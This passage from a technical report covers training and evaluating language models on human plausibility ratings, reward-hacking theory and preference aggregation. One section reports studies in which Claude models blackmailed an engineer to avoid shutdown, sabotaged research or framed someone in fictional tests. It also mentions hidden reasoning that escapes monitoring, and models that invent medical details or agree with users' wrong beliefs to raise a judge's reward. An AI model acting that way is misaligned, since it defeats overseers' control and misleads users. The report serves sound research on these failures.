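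A developer can run a short trial to find out whether, for a particular project, RL helps more than further SFT. The trial uses three copies of the same SFT checkpoint. The first gets more SFT and the second gets RL, with the same stories, the same trainable parts and similar computing time. The third gets SFT on the extra stories that the money spent on RL could have bought. The developer compares all three on held-out ratings, using a proper scoring rule as well as accuracy. Each version needs at least three runs, because a difference of one or two points between single runs may be chance.

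## Testing the trained model

Comparing SFT with RL is of little use if the test is too easy or if a model can pass it without following the stories. The natural first test is how well the model's judgements agree with people's, but a model can score highly by using a shortcut. A model that rates stories well may also write or recommend things it would itself rate as implausible.

### Agreement with new raters

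The basic test uses stories and raters that played no part in training. SemEval-2026 Task 5, the competition that used AmbiStory, scored entries on two measures. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the stories by the model's ratings and by the raters' average ratings, then compares the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the order matters, so a model that rated every story half a point too high could still score 1.

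The second measure, which SemEval calls accuracy within standard deviation, is the share of predictions that lie within one standard deviation of the raters' average. If the standard deviation is below 1, the margin is 1 point.

This is a lenient test. The ratings of Mia's story have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.65, so any prediction from 0.85 to 4.15 counts as correct. A model that picked a whole number from 1 to 5 at random would be right 80% of the time. Only 5 counts as wrong, and two of the ten raters gave that answer. If five raters had answered 1 and the other five had answered 5, every answer would count as correct.

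Contested items like this are common in AmbiStory. In *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, Islam and Erana (2026) found that the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on about 65% of the development and test items. On 17% to 18% of them, one rater gave a 1 and another a 5. Islam and Erana also point out that the measure can reject answers that people gave. For example, with ratings of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, it rejects a 1, which two of the five raters chose, and accepts a 2, which nobody chose.

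Because of this leniency, a developer who looks only at accuracy can miss what training achieved. Gehring and Roth tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that, before SFT, answered 2 or 4 on 99% of items, yet its accuracy was 66.3%. SFT on the rounded average ratings raised accuracy only to 69.8%, but raised the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.73.

### The SemEval results

*SRCB at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, a language model fine-tuned to predict the score and write an explanation. Islam and Erana came fourth without training any models. They asked six commercial models for ratings in three ways and averaged the answers, and they added four more models after the competition. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) describes the ninth-placed system, which used GPT-4o and a prompt with explicit rules,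 such as giving a 1 or 2 if the ending clearly contradicts the meaning. Sumanathilaka and colleagues came tenth by combining the predictions of five models.

| System | Rank correlation | Accuracy within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.00 | 45.4% |
| Always answering 4 | undefined | 55.8% |
| Sumanathilaka and colleagues (10th) | 0.72 | 79.7% |
| Wu, Markchom and Liang (9th) | 0.73 | 79.4% |
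| Islam and Erana (4th) | 0.83 | 88% |
| The same, with ten models | 0.85 | 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues (1st) | 0.86 | 93% |
| Best human rater in each group | 0.83 | 89.2% |

The win shows that supervised training on plausibility ratings can work very well, at least for predicting averages. Averaging untrained models worked almost as well, so a developer should compare a trained model with such an average before attributing good results to the training.

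Small fine-tuned models did much worse. Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model either to give one rating or to imitate five raters. Imitating five raters gave a higher rank correlation on the test set (0.37 against 0.24) but lower accuracy (52.8% against 55.0%). With a Gemma model of the same size, imitating five raters was worse on both measures. The main reason to train a model this way would be to get ratings that vary as much as real ones, and neither measure reflects this.

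Scores on development items can also be misleading. Wu, Markchom and Liang fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, a language model with 335 million parameters, and its rank correlation dropped from 0.64 on the development set to 0.53 on the test set. They think the model had trouble with unfamiliar words. But the development words were also absent from the data they first trained on, so part of the drop probably comes from choosing settings that happened to suit the development set.

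In another experiment, they trained a model with an extra loss that ignored errors within one standard deviation, much as the competition's accuracy measure does. Together with other changes to the loss, this improved accuracy and rank correlation on the development set. On the test set, both were lower with the extra loss than without it.

### How well could any model do?

The top systems scored higher than the best human raters, but this does not mean that they judge plausibility better than people. Gehring and Roth compared each rater with the others who had rated the same items, and took the best score in each group. The raters gave their own opinions in whole numbers, and most people's opinions differ from the average, which is what the systems had to predict.

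Agreement between raters gives a better idea of the ceiling. Gehring and Roth report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.506, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this is roughly the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a five-person average:

5 × 0.506 / (1 + 4 × 0.506) = 0.84

The averages of two separate five-person panels should also have about this correlation. A model that predicted the whole population's average opinion exactly would have a correlation of about 0.91 with a panel's average, the square root of this figure, because the panel's average is still partly due to chance. A typical single rater would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the average of four others.

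These estimates are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlation rather than rank correlation and assumes that raters' errors are independent. They suggest that the winner's 0.86 is about as good as asking five more people, and that a score of 0.95 on such data would be suspicious. Such a score might mean that test items had leaked into the model's training data.

### Comparing whole distributions

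A model can score perfectly on both SemEval measures without predicting how much raters disagree. One way to test this is the Wasserstein distance, which is how many points the ratings in one distribution would have to move, on average, to match another. Faisal, Shah and colleagues used it in training their entry, described in *ConTexT at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026). The table gives this distance for four predictions for Mia's story.

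| Predicted distribution | Predicted average | Distance from the ten ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% on 2 and 50% on 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% on each rating | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 20% | 2.5 | 0 |

The second prediction has exactly the right average, but it is further from the raters than spreading the probability evenly.

Distances are hard to interpret when panels are small. Suppose the ten ratings exactly match how the whole population would answer. A model that predicted those shares perfectly would be about 0.64 points away from a typical five-person panel, and the even spread would be about 0.78 points away. The real difference between the two models is 0.5, but the measured difference would be only 0.14. With 100 raters, the perfect model's distance would fall to about 0.15. The Brier score is therefore the better measure for small panels, as it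 was the better reward.

Errors on items that raters disagree about are also worth reporting separately. In an error analysis by Wu, Markchom and Liang, predictions missed the raters' average by 0.96 points on items whose ratings had a standard deviation of at least 1, and by 0.77 points on the rest. The accuracy measure partly hides this difference because it allows larger errors on items with more disagreement.

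### Does the model use the story?

A model could agree with raters by reacting to particular words or by learning a habit of the item writers. Developers can look for these shortcuts by changing an item and checking whether the model's rating changes as it should.

| Test | Changed version of Mia's story | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the item | "Mia's phone tumbled down the staircase. It was still working." | The rating stays about the same |
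| Reverse the answers | 1 now means plausible and 5 means implausible | A 2 becomes a 4 |
| Remove context | "It still worked." | The model becomes less certain |
| Use another language | The same story in Turkish | The rating matches those of Turkish speakers |

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Islam and Erana tested GPT-5 nano on the same development items with three different prompts. Its average score on the two measures was 0.67 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, 0.74 with a plain question and 0.80 when it rated both meanings of the word together. A score from a single prompt partly reflects that prompt, so it is better to test several and report the range.

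AmbiStory includes stories without endings, which can be used to test how the model handles missing context. Adding an ending changed people's average rating of a meaning by about 0.8 points. People were also more decisive when a story had an ending. For stories with endings, 34% of the rounded averages were 1 or 5, compared with 22% for stories without them. The fine-tuned Llama model gave a 1 or a 5 to 32% of stories with endings and 31% of those without, so it was about as decisive when the most important evidence was missing.

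GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.5% with endings and 71.3% without. The reasoning model o3 was about as accurate with endings as without. In one story without an ending, Emma has a stressful week and "took three shots that day". Every rater gave the alcoholic meaning of "shots" a 3, while the models' ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

### Ambiguous sentences in Turkish

In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) tested whether people and language models use plausibility to interpret ambiguous sentences. One Turkish test sentence says that the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong. The grammar allows either person to have run away, but it is more plausible that the fashion model did.

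The study used 40 such sentences. Plausibility favoured the main noun (the bodyguard's position in the example) in half of them and the other noun in the rest. Separate ratings confirmed which reading was more plausible. Native speakers read each sentence and quickly answered a question about who had done the action. Karakaş recruited 102 people and kept 86, leaving out those who were unusually fast or slow.

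Karakaş gave each language model two continuations of the sentence, one for each reading, instead of having it answer the question. The continuation with the higher average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. The table shows how often people and models chose the main noun.

| | When plausibility favoured the main noun | When it favoured the other noun | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
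| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Turkish version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 90% | −20 points |

People clearly used plausibility. None of the models reliably shifted in the right direction, and a finer analysis of Qwen3's probabilities found a statistically significant shift in the wrong direction.

The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is stronger than this evidence supports. Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only 20 sentences and the other models on 40, too few even to rule out a human-sized shift for the DeepSeek model. The probability of a continuation also depends on its wording, so a model may have given one kind of phrase a higher probability regardless of what the sentence meant. Two of the three models were very small, none had any reported training on plausibility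 ratings, and Karakaş did not test the strongest models for Turkish.

The design is still worth copying. A developer can write pairs of stories in which one detail changes what is plausible, have people rate both versions, and give the trained model the same question people answered. In Mia's case, the stairs could be stone in one version and thickly carpeted in the other. If the model rates both versions 2, its ratings do not reflect that difference, even if its average score is good.

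### When training teaches the shortcut

Training can make a model rely more on shortcuts even as its main score rises. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A typical hard question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are.

The researchers first checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a sample of each dataset, asked it to suggest simple rules that might give the answer, and tried those rules on other items. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features such as an option's length predicted the right answer. Four datasets had shortcuts. One of these was Hi-ToM, where a single rule was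 right 95% of the time, and 99% of the time on the questions with the most layers of belief. The rule was to find the first person named in the question and answer with the object's location when that person left.

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts, and tested them on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM.

| Model and test | No training | SFT | RL with written reasoning | RL without written reasoning |
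|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model on ExploreToM | 49.5% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| 3B model on Hi-ToM | 38.5% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| 7B model on ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| 7B model on Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

Every training method raised accuracy above 93% on questions like those in the ExploreToM training data but lowered it on Hi-ToM. RL didn't prevent this drop, since it rewards a right answer however the model reached it. Hi-ToM is an imperfect test of reasoning because it has its own shortcut, but the drop shows that what the models learned from ExploreToM didn't help them on Hi-ToM.

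The shortcuts also obscured which training method was best. On OpenToM, a dataset in which the check found no shortcuts, the 7B model scored 46.4% before training, 78.7% after RL without reasoning, 83.1% after SFT and 89.1% after RL with reasoning. On ExploreToM, the order of the three methods was reversed. The SFT models answered without reasoning, so the comparison does not separate the effects of RL and reasoning before answering. Each question also has one right answer, so the result may not carry over to contested ratings.

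The same check is easy to run on plausibility data. A developer can show a language model 100 training items with their ratings and ask it for simple rules, such as "endings that mention a cause get higher ratings". Any rule that also predicts the ratings of other items well needs further testing. Some of these rules will reflect real plausibility. To find out which, the developer can edit stories to try to break each rule and check whether people's ratings still follow it.

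### Does the model act on its judgements?

A model may correctly rate an ending as implausible and then write that same ending when asked for a story, because training on one task does not necessarily change how the model does the other. The best evidence on this difference between rating and writing comes from research on how AI assistants behave in ethical dilemmas, so it bears on plausibility only indirectly.

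In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. Depending on the test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

Training on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, 30 million tokens in all, reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted the instruction before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with about 85 million tokens.

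A very different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, yet training on this advice changed how the model acted in its own dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall misbehaviour score in a broader automated assessment, which covers situations unlike the training data. Training directly on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour on such held-out measures, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that it can make problems harder to detect without removing them.

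The quality of the advice greatly affected the misbehaviour rate. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

So training a model on judgements about someone else's situation can affect its own conduct, and examples that explain their reasons seem to work better. But the experiments used older models and tests designed by the models' developer, and the advice data was the best of many datasets the researchers tried, so ordinary attempts may do much worse. Lindsey (2026), from the same company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

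OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports negative results. The researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through RL. The two studies used different models and documents, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

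Since training carries over so unevenly, asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Reading its written reasoning may not be enough either, because Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

The simplest way to test whether a plausibility model applies its judgement when it writes is to have it write endings to new stories and later rate them, with no indication of who wrote them. If it often gives its own endings a 1 or a 2, its judgement is not guiding its writing. Human ratings of the same endings are also needed, because a model that rates everything it writes highly would pass this test.

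A second test checks whether plausibility training has changed the model's advice. A model that has learned that customers often keep excess change should still advise a customer to give it back. None of the studies above tested this, but a developer can ask the model for advice on a few hundred such situations before and after training and compare the answers.

### A short test plan

Each step compares the untrained model, the SFT model and the final model.

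1. Ask 20 new raters about each of 200 new stories. These 4,000 ratings would cost about $1,330 at the price Palta and colleagues paid. Report the rank correlation and the Brier score, along with the correlation between two random halves of the raters.
2. Repeat the test with reworded stories, several prompts, a reversed scale and the decisive sentence removed.
3. Write 50 pairs of stories that differ in one important detail, and check whether the model's ratings move in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount.
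4. Test the model on plausibility data from another source, and in every language in which people will use it.
5. Have the model do the job it is meant for, such as writing endings or giving advice, and compare what it does with the ratings it gives when asked.

A model should not be released if it scores higher than the untrained model in step 1 but clearly lower in step 3, 4 or 5. Such a model has probably learned something specific to the test items, as the models trained on ExploreToM did. Its good score would lead people to trust it in the situations where training has made it worse, whereas the developer will know that a model that does poorly in every step is weak.

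## What can and cannot be guaranteed about human preferences

Passing such a plan shows that a model did well on a sample of cases. Claims about other cases, or about what people want, need further assumptions, which become harder to meet as the claims get stronger.

### Average performance on similar cases

The guarantee with the fewest assumptions concerns a model's average score. Suppose each test item earns between 0 and 1, and the developer draws *n* items independently from the same kind of cases that the model will meet in use. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the test average misses the true average by *t* or more is at most

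2 exp(−2*nt*²)

Setting this chance to 5% gives *t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). Hu and colleagues tested their models on 468 sets of product pictures, so *t* is 0.063 and the true average is within 6.3 points of the test score with 95% confidence, whatever the model. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,400 sets.

The margin grows when the assumptions fail. AmbiStory's 942 test items would give a margin of 4.4 points if they were independent, but six items share each story. Treating the 157 stories as the independent units raises the margin to 10.8 points. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints on the same 468 items favours those that scored well by chance, so the margin has to hold for all 20 at once, which makes it 8.5 points. If the stories or raters in the test differ from those in use, adding test items won't correct for the difference.

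An average also reveals little about rare failures. If a model fails badly in 0.1% of cases, a test with 468 items has a 63% chance of containing none of those cases. Even a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.64%, or 6,400 failures in a million replies.

### How training magnifies a small reward error

RL changes which answers the model gives, so a reward that was accurate on the old answers may be inaccurate on the new ones. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's answers are bad and have a true value of 0, but the reward mistakenly scores them 1. All other answers have a true value of 0.5 and score 0.5. The reward's average error on the reference model's answers is then 0.001.

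At the optimum of training with a KL penalty of weight β, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the bad answers over the others by 148 when β is 0.1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.05.

| | Reference model | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bad answer | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
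| Average true value | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Making the bad answers ten times rarer at the start would help little. With β at 0.05, they would still make up 69% of the optimal policy's answers. A short training run may stop long before reaching that optimum, but then the protection comes from stopping early rather than from the small average error.

A win rate calculated with the same reward would not reveal the problem either. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) discusses a simpler method, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chosen answer has a higher reward than a fresh answer from the original model *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 99% of the time for 99 samples, even when the true loss is growing.

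Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees that the trained policy is close to the best one. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can produce a very poor policy. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference model does not remove this risk.

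The average error can be made "sufficiently low" when there are few possible answers. If the model gives each of five ratings a probability of at least 5%, an average error of 0.001 limits the error on any one rating to 0.001/0.05, or 0.02. A written ending can have a probability below one in a billion, so the same average error puts no useful limit on the error for that ending. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that when the training data cover the relevant answers poorly, some magnification of the error is unavoidable in the worst case.

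### When two rewards can never conflict

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a reward can be simpler than the true goal but never conflict with it. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other.

Getting the order of the answers right is not enough. Here are invented values for three endings to Mia's story:

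| Ending | True value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The screen cracked | 1 | 1 |
| The phone landed in a laundry basket | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The phone turned into a bird | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the endings in the same order. A model that always writes the basket ending has an average true value of 0.6 and an average reward of 0.4. A model that writes the cracked screen half the time and the bird half the time averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the basket to the mixture therefore raises the reward and lowers the true value.

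Skalse and colleagues prove that when a model may use any probabilities, two rewards avoid every such conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one is constant. For a single story, ranking all policies identically means that one reward is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the highest reward are considered. For a finite list of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, there is always a different reward that never conflicts with the true one, but the developer's reward may not be that one. With so few checkpoints, people can rate samples from each directly.

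Under the theorem, even a loss of 0.001 counts as a conflict, so a conflict need not be serious. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. They conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise a learned reward and check the resulting policy before using it.

### Stronger assumptions that do give guarantees

*PoEM* (2026) notes that if the reward is within ε of the true value for every possible answer, each policy's average reward is within ε of its true average. The policy with the highest average reward is then at most 2ε worse than the policy with the highest true average, because its own average reward may be ε too high and that policy's ε too low. If the error is at most 0.02 on every answer, the loss is at most 0.04. It is hard to know whether the error is small on every possible answer, including endings that nobody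 has written yet.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the reward and the true value have a positive correlation *r* on the reference model's answers. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (gain in reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With a correlation of 0.9, a reward gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations if χ² is 1, but does not guarantee any true gain if χ² is 9.

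The chi-squared divergence rises much faster than the KL divergence when rare answers become common. In the example where bad answers make up 96% of answers at the optimum, the KL divergence is 6.4 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 914. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest penalising the chi-squared divergence because this provides a guarantee that the usual KL penalty does not.

They also tested both penalties on a language model, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, but the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. So in practice, using a well-chosen penalty mattered far more than its type. The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation, and a sample of 468 answers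 from the reference model could easily miss the bad ones that lower it.

Human feedback can repair a reward before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that optimising its repaired reward cannot leave the policy worse than the reference model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers people should label for such a repair. They prove that

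loss ≤ coverage factor × variance of the remaining error / (2β)

The loss is how far the trained model falls short of one trained on the true value, measured by true value minus the KL penalty. The variance is that of the error on the labelled sample. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of any answer's probability under a model to its probability in that sample, taken over the trained model, the ideal model and the models between them. In the worked example, if the labelled answers come from the reference model and β is 0.05, the factor is 957 and the bound is about 9.6, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

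A better sample contains the answers that training would make common. Dandapanthula and colleagues start from a model trained on the faulty reward, give extra weight to its rarer answers and collect labels for those. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so a model could raise its score by inventing vital signs. A stronger model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and another rewrote the judge's rubric to fit those labels.

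| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| The original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| The proposed sample | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user stated a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising the judge's reward raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%. The same number of labels on the proposed sample reduced it to 2.1%.

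A plausibility project can copy the idea with a trial run of RL. People rate the endings that the trial produces, the developer corrects the reward, and training starts again from the SFT model. The proof that the sample is the best choice assumes that the true value lies close to the original judge's scores, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues admit a developer usually can't verify. The two experiments are encouraging, but neither used human labels.

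### Why plausibility ratings cannot identify preferences

Everything so far assumes that the true value is what the ratings measure. If the goal is to satisfy people's preferences, plausibility ratings are the wrong measurement, even with perfect training.

Suppose farmers and festival organisers agree on how plausible every event is, including rain on Saturday. The farmers want rain and the organisers do not. The general proof is short:

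1. Let one group value each event *e* at *u*(*e*), and let the other value it at −*u*(*e*). Let both groups give identical plausibility ratings. This is possible because believing that something could happen does not require wanting it.
2. A training method that uses only the ratings receives the same data from both groups. It must therefore produce the same model for both, or the same mix of models if training involves chance.
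3. Now the model has to choose between two events that *u* values differently. If it picks the one that the farmers prefer with probability *s*, it picks the one that the organisers prefer with probability 1 − *s*. At least one of these is 50% or less, so for at least one group the model does no better than a coin toss.

More raters, a better reward or a longer training run cannot help, because none of them changes the second step of the proof. A trained model can still have learned a good deal about preferences from web text, such as that most people dislike broken phones, but the plausibility ratings do not guarantee that what it learned is right.

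The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want as well as what they expect. Asking which of two replies they prefer mixes the two. Someone may prefer the advice to keep the excess change only because they expect that nobody will notice. *RLHS* (2025) points out that a model can influence such expectations and so win approval for advice that turns out badly. In its method, the evaluator judges a simulated outcome instead of predicting one. A developer could also collect separate ratings of how likely each outcome is and how much people would like it. Plausibility ratings would then be useful for judging likelihood.

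Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose including this information lowers satisfaction by one point for each of the richer 80% and raises it by ten points for each of the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average value.

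*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys several kinds of slightly richer data that can help. With one comparison per person, a population in which nobody cares gives the same 50–50 result as one split evenly between two passionate camps. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time someone takes to choose gives some information about how strongly they feel.

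### The voting rule inside a reward model

Even complete information about what each person wants does not determine what a single model should do. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but 45% of people rank A last, while everyone ranks B first or second.

The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. A averages 1.10 points, B 1.45 and C 0.45, so B wins. An equivalent measure is how often an answer beats a randomly chosen rival, which is 55% of the time for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C.

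Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard reward learning applies this rule without anyone having chosen it. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, most commonly the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts. This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate equals its actual one, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

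In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The reward model then predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. RL with β at 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, would raise B's probability above 99%.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of all pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models, however, calculate their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right one.

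Choices that look like routine data preparation can change the winner:

- **Keeping only majority labels.** A wins both of its comparisons, so it becomes the top answer. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority.
- **Leaving out C.** Only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it 55 to 45, although nobody ranked C first.
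- **Adding paraphrases.** With nine near-identical versions of A among the candidates, each has a slightly higher average win rate than B. Language models often produce such near-copies when a developer samples answers for comparison.
- **Asking for ratings.** Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ordinary regression on numerical ratings learns the average, so strong feelings count for more. But raters can then gain influence by exaggerating.

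Raters can manipulate the Borda count too. If A's supporters falsely claim to rank B last, the averages become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and A wins.

The Borda count can still be a reasonable rule. B is a sensible compromise if the aim is to avoid answers that many people dislike, and the Borda count gives the same order as average satisfaction when individual differences are similar for every answer. Critics object that it favours bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a rule, so developers who don't choose one deliberately still end up using one.

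### How much any rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average satisfaction can be lost by learning only from comparisons. They divide the highest average satisfaction that any policy could achieve by the average the trained policy achieves, and call the largest value of this ratio over all populations the distortion. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

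The result depends on how consistently people choose the answer they value more. Suppose a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, so for every method there is some population that gets at most about 39% of the satisfaction it could have had.

Nash learning from human feedback nearly reaches the theoretical minimum for worst-case distortion. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time in direct comparisons with those of any other policy. When people's choices are very consistent, the worst-case distortion of standard RL from human feedback is at least about twice that minimum. With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, standard RL's distortion can grow exponentially with that consistency,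 or without bound if pairs are sampled unevenly. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

Nash learning corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also recommends. When majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the rule spreads probability over several answers. When one answer beats every other, the rule always chooses that answer, so it does not protect a minority. In the example with 55% and 45%, it would always choose A, the answer that 45% of people like least.

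### Pluralistic models and their critics

Another response is to model several views instead of looking for a single winner. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable views. A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user names. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people do. For Mia's story, the three models could respectively explain why raters disagreed, predict what British raters would say, and reply "1" 40% of the time.

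Two arguments support this approach. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average preferences sounds democratic but erases legitimate differences between groups. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality share no common scale. If Berlin was right, no set of weights for combining them is correct, however good the data.

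Existing methods can train steerable models. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan trained text models to predict a named American group's most common answer to survey questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, accuracy was 67.7% using SFT and 72.3% using RL with written reasoning. For a Qwen2.5 model, it was 69.4% and 70.2%. But predicting only the most common answer discards disagreement, so the majority-label problem recurs within each group. The method also needs labelled answers from the same kind of survey.

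*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that the purpose of pluralism is to make conflicts of values visible in a conversation, and that matching a distribution of answers does not ensure this. The objection is strong for a distributional model, because someone who asks it once about Mia's phone has a 20% chance of getting a 5 and learns nothing about the other ratings. The model can avoid this by stating the whole distribution.

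Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising a model to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

*Position* (2026) accepts the criticism of single-target training but argues that pluralistic models need limits on which preferences they serve, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm society. Negotiating those limits among everyone concerned may not work, because some of the parties may hold the values that the limits should exclude. Somebody still has to set the limits, and must justify them by something other than a count of preferences.

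These objections matter less when a model only reports plausibility. Reporting that 20% of raters found Mia's story entirely believable doesn't endorse anyone's values. The objections apply in full once the model gives advice, because the developer then has to decide whose values the advice should reflect.
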